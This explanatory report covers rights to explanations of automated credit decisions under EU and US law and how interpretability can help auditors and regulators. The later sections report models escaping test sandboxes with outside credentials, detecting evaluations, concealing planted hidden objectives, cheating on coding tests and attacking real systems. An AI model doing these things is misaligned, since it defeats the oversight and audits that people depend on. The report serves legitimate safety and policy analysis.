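Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can contest the decision, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene.

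Article 15(1)(h) also gives people subject to such a decision the right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the decision's significance and expected consequences.

These articles left a gap when one company calculated a score and another acted on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed this in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, a judgment usually named after the German credit agency SCHUFA. TLT's *SCHUFA case* recounts that a bank had refused a woman a loan because of her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA could say that it had not refused the loan, and the bank could say that it had not calculated the score.

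Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. If one company's language model marks loan applications "high risk" and another company nearly always refuses to lend to those applicants, the mark itself may count as the decision.

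### What counts as meaningful information

In February 2025, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment answered a question that the SCHUFA judgment had left open, which was how much a company has to explain. A mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness too low. The agency told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information she received even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

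An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had done enough. The customer went back to court, where an expert proposed that the agency should disclose:

- the personal data it had used
- the mathematical formula
- the value it had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

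The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over about a year, so that she could check the information.

The CJEU instead requires the agency to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release about the judgment, adds that she must be able to understand how it used them. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court also ruled that a company must explain even a complicated calculation.

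The right to an explanation exists so that people can contest a decision, and few could do so using a formula they don't understand. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. A company can find this out by changing the data and running the system again, so it could give such an explanation without understanding the network's internal steps.

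The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that is merely plausible. If a lender had a chatbot write a convincing reason for a refusal, but that reason had played no part in the decision, the explanation would not meet the GDPR's requirement. Dun & Bradstreet also has to explain any difference between the result it gave the customer and the one that led to the refusal.

A company also can't refuse to explain just by claiming a trade secret. It has to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court did not have access to the formula behind COMPAS. But a judge who obtained a language model's weights would still need someone to test what they do.

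### The AI Act after the 2026 Omnibus

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for the companies that develop and use AI systems. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late. The dates are now as follows.

| Article | Who receives information | What it covers | Applies from |
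|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Organisations that use a high-risk system | Purpose, accuracy, known risks and how to interpret the output | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for certain products |
| 50 | People who interact with an AI | The fact that it is an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| 53 | Authorities, companies that build on a general-purpose model, and the public | Technical documentation, capabilities and limits, and a summary of the training data | 2 August 2025 |
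| 55 | Authorities | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models, whose developers must also test them and reduce risks | 2 August 2025 |
| 86 | People affected by certain decisions | The role of the AI and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, but probably without practical effect until December 2027 |

The listed uses in the first row come from Annex III of the Act. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) names credit assessment, employment and education among them. Article 13 requires the developer of such a system to make it transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output. The instructions must also describe any features that help to explain the output, but only "where applicable", which leaves room for systems with few such features.

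Article 50 requires chatbot developers to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, but it doesn't require any reply to be explained. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* points out that the Omnibus didn't change the date this disclosure duty takes effect. However, the Omnibus gave developers until 2 December 2026 to start marking generated content in a form that software can detect, if their systems were already on the market.

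Article 53 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A bank that builds a chatbot on one of them can expect information about what the model can and can't do. The bank's customers can read only the public summary of the training data, which wouldn't let them trace a particular reply. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

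#### The uncertain start of Article 86

Article 86 comes closest to a general right to have AI decisions explained. As reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, it applies when an organisation makes a decision using the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, with one exception. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then clearly explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

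It is hard to determine when Article 86 starts to apply. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86*, written before the Omnibus, gives 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus neither amends Article 86 nor lists it among the provisions it postpones. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk under Annex III don't apply until 2 December 2027.

Under Article 111, which the Omnibus also amended, the Act now generally applies to high-risk systems already on the market before that date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes. On the most natural reading, someone refused a loan in December 2026 can't yet use Article 86, and might not be able to in 2028 either if the lender keeps an old system unchanged. A court could read these provisions differently.

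Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right (Springlex, *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*). An opinion article from AlgoSoc questions how much Article 86 adds if the GDPR already contains a right to an explanation, but concludes that the new right can still be useful. It will probably be most useful when a person considers an AI's output but makes a real choice, since the GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must allow consumers to challenge decisions effectively.

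### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The United States has no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender refuses, the notice must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough.

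The reasons a lender gives must be the ones it actually used. If the age of a car counted against an application for a car loan, the lender has to name it, even if the applicant can't see the connection. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor mattered. It can list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The CJEU goes further and requires that a customer be able to understand how a company used her data.

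The official commentary on Regulation B accepts several ways of choosing the principal reasons when a lender adds up points for different factors. One compares the applicant's points with the average for people who only just passed, and another with the average for all applicants. The factors on which the applicant falls furthest short become the reasons. With invented numbers, the two methods could disagree:

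| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for those who just passed | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing debts | 10 | 30 | 28 |
| Income | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| Time in current job | 12 | 20 | 18 |

The first method ranks debts first, with a gap of 20 points, and the second ranks income first, with a gap of 25. Both accurately describe the same calculation. A language model doesn't award separate points for each factor, so a lender that used one would have to estimate each factor's influence. Common methods for this can be misleading, as with the Shapley value of "good" in "not good".

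In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said in a circular that lenders can't use an algorithm if its complexity prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In a second circular, in 2023, it warned lenders not to pick the nearest reason from a sample form if it wasn't the real one. Both circulars appear to have been among the 67 guidance documents that the bureau withdrew in May 2025. The withdrawal removed the bureau's clearest statements about algorithms, but lenders must still give reasons under the Act and Regulation B.

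#### California and Colorado

California's privacy regulator has written rules for technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in significant decisions, such as those about loans, housing and jobs. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Businesses must tell people in advance what the technology is for and how it works. On request, they must explain its logic and how they used its output in the person's case. They can withhold trade secrets.

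These rules may help loan applicants less than they seem to. California's privacy law exempts personal information subject to the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which covers much of what banks collect from loan applicants. Applicants in California may therefore still depend mainly on the federal duty to give reasons.

As written, Colorado's 2024 AI law went further. After an unfavourable decision about a loan or a job, for example, a company would have to state the principal reasons, how and to what extent the AI contributed, and what kinds of data it used. The legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026, and legislators were still debating its contents as the new date approached. The law may have changed since, so the current version is a safer guide than the 2024 wording to what Colorado companies must explain now.

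### One loan, two sets of duties

Suppose a bank in the EU has a chatbot that answers questions about its loans. A customer describes her finances, and the chatbot recommends a loan of €10,000. She applies, and a second system, built on the same language model, reads her application and refuses it automatically.

The chatbot must make clear that it is an AI. The customer can request a copy of the personal data the bank kept from the conversation under the GDPR. But she generally can't demand an explanation of why the chatbot recommended that loan, because a recommendation she is free to ignore is not normally a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Other laws may still make the bank responsible for misleading advice.

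The law treats the refusal differently, even though the same weights produced it. The customer can demand an explanation under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR. If the decision was necessary for a contract or based on her consent, she can also contest it and ask for a human to intervene. National laws based on the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which apply from 20 November 2026, should also entitle her to a clear explanation and a review. The rights under these national laws cover assessments that are only partly automated, so they reduce the gap left by the delay to Article 86.

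To explain the refusal, the bank could change one detail of her application at a time and run each version repeatedly. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| Version of the application | Approvals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| As submitted | 10 |
| Monthly debt payments of €400 instead of €700 | 85 |
| Monthly income of €2,600 instead of €2,400 | 15 |
| Same facts, written in more formal language | 45 |

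The bank could truthfully tell the customer that lower debts would probably have led to approval. The difference a higher income made is small enough to be chance. But an explanation that mentioned only debts would leave out the effect of her writing style and the fact that the same application sometimes succeeds, both of which are part of the procedure the bank applied. The bank would do better to correct these faults than to explain them. For example, it could have the model extract the figures and then apply a simple formula to them, much as Leonelli proposes for benefits. A bank that tested only debts and income would not notice the problem.

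The customer might also ask the chatbot why the bank refused her. Unless the chatbot has a record of such tests, it can only give a likely reason, which she could mistake for the bank's official explanation.

From December 2027, the second system would count as high-risk if it were new or its design had changed significantly. The bank would then also need information from the model's developer. The amended Article 25, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the company that supplies the model to agree in writing what information and technical access it will provide. The chatbot would not become high-risk just because it uses the same model, since its purpose is to answer questions, not to assess creditworthiness.

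A chatbot meant only to advise may still make what the law treats as a decision. If the chatbot secretly rated the customer during the conversation and the bank relied heavily on this rating, the SCHUFA judgment suggests that the rating could itself be an automated decision. US law has a similar rule. A lender that evaluates what a customer tells it and says it would turn her down has treated her inquiry as an application, so it owes her a notice with reasons. A chatbot that assessed her finances and replied "You wouldn't qualify" could trigger this duty before she had filled in a form.

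### Does any law require an account of the internal calculation?

People affected by a decision can mostly demand to know its main factors and, in the EU and California, the general logic linking them to the result. Companies that use a system can expect to learn its purpose and limits. None of the laws discussed here entitles a loan applicant to know which neurons or circuits produced a refusal. The CJEU would accept a full description of the steps as an explanation only if it was also concise and intelligible.

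The AI Act's documentation rules come closer. A developer of a general-purpose model must record its architecture, its number of parameters, how it was trained and what it was designed to optimise. The developer must also document "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable", and the Act has similar wording for high-risk systems. If "parameters" means weights, nobody could fully comply for a large language model, since Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could describe hardly any of the weights they sampled from even a small one.

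The legislators probably meant something less demanding, such as the main settings and design choices, and the phrase "as applicable" allows developers to argue this. The documentation goes to authorities, which can demand further information and inspect companies, rather than to the people a system has refused.

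## What interpretability can show auditors and regulators

An auditor wants to know how a model will behave in future conversations, unlike a refused loan applicant, who wants an explanation of one decision. Most auditors test a model from outside by sending it prompts and judging its replies. These tests are becoming harder to trust because recent models often detect that they are being tested.

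Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software. The models could solve most of the tasks only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. But it also voiced suspicions of being in a test more often than earlier Claude models. The lower rate may mean that the model is safer, or that it behaves better when it suspects a test. Auditors who can read and change its activations can investigate the second possibility.

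### A model with a hidden objective

In the best-known trial of internal inspection, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a secret objective and asked four teams to find it. The objective was to do whatever the reward models used in preference training score highly, even when users wouldn't want it.

The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases and to conceal its objective when asked. The model also exploited biases that training had never rewarded, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models, not just a list of odd habits.

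The teams had three days and didn't know what the objective was or how the researchers had trained the model. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only prompt the model, did not. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data.

This is evidence that access helps, but four teams is a very small sample. If one team was going to fail regardless of access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the restricted one. The successful teams also had both the weights and the training data, so their results don't show how much inspecting the network added to reading the documents. An auditor who finds thousands of training documents about the biases of reward models has a strong clue without examining the network's activations.

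### Inspection tools against questioning

Researchers need many models and many attempts to compare tools properly. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models and used an AI agent instead of the human teams to investigate them. Each model was a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers.

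The researchers taught each behaviour using either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They also used two methods to stop the models from confessing. One trained a model to imitate evasive replies, and the other did this and also penalised confessions. Combining the 14 behaviours with each teaching method and each method of preventing confessions produced 56 models.

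The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any guess described the hidden behaviour. They repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| A second AI writes many pieces of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
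| A second AI sets up many conversations in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| A second AI writes many openings that the model's replies must begin with | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work without reading activations, but they require more control than an ordinary chat window usually gives. The five internal tools were two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and the logit lens, which applies the network's final scoring weights to an earlier layer. On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and imitated evasive replies, the internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained to hide their behaviour more thoroughly, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

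An extra tool can make an audit worse by misleading the agent. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. In other cases the agent received good evidence but failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the answers needed to pass the tests. The sparse autoencoder found features for the format of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

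Internal tools could still make a large difference in some cases. For one model biased against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. It succeeded in 15 attempts with each of two of the tools that used a second AI.

A stronger agent might make better use of the internal evidence, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. Newer internal tools may also help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model using natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into sentences. These agents did better than agents with other tools, and some succeeded without seeing the training data. This was a different test with only one target model, so the result can't be compared with the percentages in the table.

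All 56 models in *AuditBench* had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that has none. An authority would need to know this before acting on a finding. Since the agent made ten guesses, even a successful audit could include nine wrong ones that someone would have to check.

### Internal evidence in system cards

Developers already use evidence from inside a model when they decide whether to release it, and they publish some of that evidence in system cards, which report a new model's test results. Anthropic's recent card for Claude Sonnet 5, for example, reports that the model mentions being tested much more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations "appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage". Anthropic adds that this awareness has so far had only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

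Testers outside the company could check part of this by giving Sonnet 5 their own tests and counting how often it mentions the tests. They can't check the claim about the model's internal representations without access to its activations, which Anthropic doesn't give the public.

Anthropic also inhibited Claude Opus 4.6's representations of being in a test, then repeated its tests of deception, sycophancy and other behaviour. If a model deceived users in 2% of tests normally and 8% with these representations inhibited, some of its good behaviour would seem to depend on representing the situation as a test. Inhibiting them might also damage the model in some other way, so researchers need to compare the effect with that of equally large changes in unrelated directions. In the card for a later model, Anthropic reported that this kind of inhibition increased that model's deceptive behaviour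 more than it had in other recent models.

During the same audit of Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to find cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They supported these findings with other methods. They also released their code and trained autoencoders for several open models, so outsiders can test whether the method works in general, though they can't repeat the findings about Opus 4.6.

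*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, praises the card for being honest about its limits but finds some of its conclusions more confident than its methods justify. One reason is that the evaluators are largely Claude models too, so their agreement that a model is safe may only reflect a shared blind spot.

The objection also matters for the larger argument that Anthropic builds on such evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is present everywhere but unknown to the company. Four weaker claims support this conclusion. Experience with earlier models and the company's assessment of current ones each make such misalignment unlikely. Experiments with deliberately bad training and a review of how the company actually trained its models each make it "somewhat unlikely".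 Together, these claims can support the stronger conclusion only if they could fail separately. But a model that recognised tests and behaved well in them could mislead the company in both its past experience and its current assessment. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

According to Help Net Security, the UK AI Security Institute, METR and a group called Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. That makes Anthropic's results easier to trust, though such testing doesn't necessarily involve access to a model's activations. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 cites external testing to support its conclusions about the model's ability to do AI research. For its low rating of the risk from misalignment, it refers to the company's own *Risk Report*.

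### Monitoring models at a bank

Banks have had to justify their models to regulators for longer than AI companies have. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2025), a paper by two quantitative analysts at Barclays, proposes using interpretability to meet this requirement. Its experiments cover credit risk, trading, sentiment analysis, bias and hallucination.

They used the logit lens and a form of activation patching on GPT-2, and sparse autoencoders on Google's Gemma. In the monitoring they describe, a bank would run a document through the model and record which features become active and how strongly. The bank could then use labels written by another AI to check whether the features behind an assessment concern something relevant, such as a company's debts, or something that should play no part in it. It could also suppress a feature it considered improper.

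Interpretability methods cannot guarantee ethical behavior, although Tatsat and Shater write that advanced tools "can ensure AI systems remain ethical". Sparse autoencoders leave some of a model's activations unexplained, so a bank could miss a bias even if every feature it reviewed looked proper. For any risk the bank can define in advance, a simple probe may work better, as it did when DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests to Gemma.

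The paper gives its authors' own views, not the bank's, and acknowledges that few firms have adopted the approach. Shater and Tatsat discussed their monitoring method in an October 2026 podcast, *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026). Bank employees developed the method, but this isn't evidence that Barclays relies on it for decisions. To use it that way, a bank would have to run an open model such as Gemma or persuade its supplier to provide the activations.

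### Can inspection rule out a problem?

In his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sets a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He compares this to a brain scan that would reveal a tendency to lie or seek power, or a weakness that jailbreaks could exploit. He considers this urgent mainly because AI may become extremely powerful within a few years, and he thinks it would be unacceptable for people to know so little about how such systems work. He also wants a check that is separate from training, because training may teach a model to look safe without making it safe.

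Nanda took a more pessimistic view in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). Current tools make errors and leave part of each calculation unexplained, and a deceptive plan could be in that part. Researchers also have no complete list of a model's real concepts to check their results against, so they can't be sure they have found everything. He recommends using interpretability as one layer of protection among several, rather than depending on outside tests, which a capable model could recognise and pass.

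The two positions are closer than they look, because a tool could detect most problems and still miss a carefully hidden one. They differ more over what an audit that finds nothing is worth. If p is the probability of a hidden problem before the audit, d is the chance that the auditor would find it, and the auditor never raises a false alarm, then

probability of a problem after a clean audit = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

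With an invented starting probability of 10%, the results are:

| Chance of finding a problem that exists | Probability of a problem after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 22% | 8.0% |
| 58% | 4.5% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

The first rate is the average across tools for the hardest models in *AuditBench*, and the second is the best tool's average across all 56 models. At the first rate, a clean audit hardly changes the probability. A regulator who wants assurance needs a rate near the third, and nobody knows the rate for a real chatbot. Researchers can measure a rate only on models whose secrets they planted, and Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which of their training methods best matches the difficulty of auditing future models.

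It is much easier to show that a model has a problem than to show that it has none. If an activation oracle suggests that a model is biased against regulation, the auditor can ask the model about several bills and see whether the bias appears. If it does, the model's answers are evidence of the bias, even if the oracle is unreliable.

Nanda's layers would help most if they missed different problems. Two methods that each miss 40% of problems would together miss 16% if their failures were unrelated, but 40% if they missed the same ones. *AuditBench* gives some reason to worry that the failures overlap. The internal tools helped on some of the models trained on documents, and the best outside tools also made most of their gains on models trained that way. Hardly any tool helped with the most difficult models.

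Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed its priorities. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding networks by breaking them into parts. It now gives more attention to monitoring models and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, including incidents in which Claude attacked real computer systems. Finding the cause of a known failure is closer to what current methods can do than proving that a model has no faults, though the team hasn't necessarily given up Amodei's goal.

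One reason for the change is that written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These findings fit Horvitz and West's (2026) warning that the gap in understanding between people and AI systems is widening. If a model's text reveals less each year, a tool that reads its activations may be worth using even if it misses a lot.

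Auditors can use such tools only if developers let them. In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argue that auditors need more than the ability to send prompts. With access to the weights and activations, auditors can design stronger attacks, look for the causes of a behaviour and fine-tune the model to see what abilities it may be hiding. Documents about training and earlier tests can help them decide where to look. Because developers worry about leaks, Casper and colleagues suggest technical, physical and legal safeguards, such as having auditors work on the developer's premises.

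*AuditBench* doesn't contradict them, although its best tools worked from outside the model. Even those tools had to prompt the model in ways that many commercial products don't allow, and the successful teams in the 2025 experiment had the training data.

### What authorities can demand

Until August 2026, EU officials depended on companies to volunteer access to the most advanced models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported in May that OpenAI had offered the European Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but that Anthropic had not yet offered access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings about it.

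The Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand information, obtain access to models to evaluate them, and require developers to reduce risks. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

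Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, the Commission may ask for a model's weights, its source code and the ability to "inspect and modify the system state" while interacting with the model. That appears broad enough to cover almost every interpretability method, including probes, steering and activation patching. The access can match what the developer's own employees have, as long as it is appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, which would make it harder for the company to prepare a model for their tests.

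The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with the developer over at least the previous 12 months. This could rule out some of the most qualified people, since much of the research on the leading chatbots is done inside the companies that make them or in partnership with those companies.

In late August, the Commission sent its first formal requests for information, which Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides into two groups. One concerned safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The Commission didn't name the recipients at first, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen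 KI-Angriffen* identifies OpenAI and Anthropic as two of them. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. It is building secure test environments for this purpose, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

With its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed on 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The laws in California and New York also impose safety and reporting duties but don't require an annual audit of this kind.

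The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. From 1 January 2028, each must also hire an auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the Act's rules on that plan and related reports. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, but may remove trade secrets and security details.

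The auditor examines the company's compliance, and the audit duty does not specifically require anyone to inspect a model's weights or activations. A developer could follow its plan exactly, receive a favourable report and still release a model with a hidden objective that its tests had missed. But the auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The same part of the Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. If a developer's system card cites internal evidence that a catastrophic risk is low, an auditor would have grounds to ask for the data behind it.
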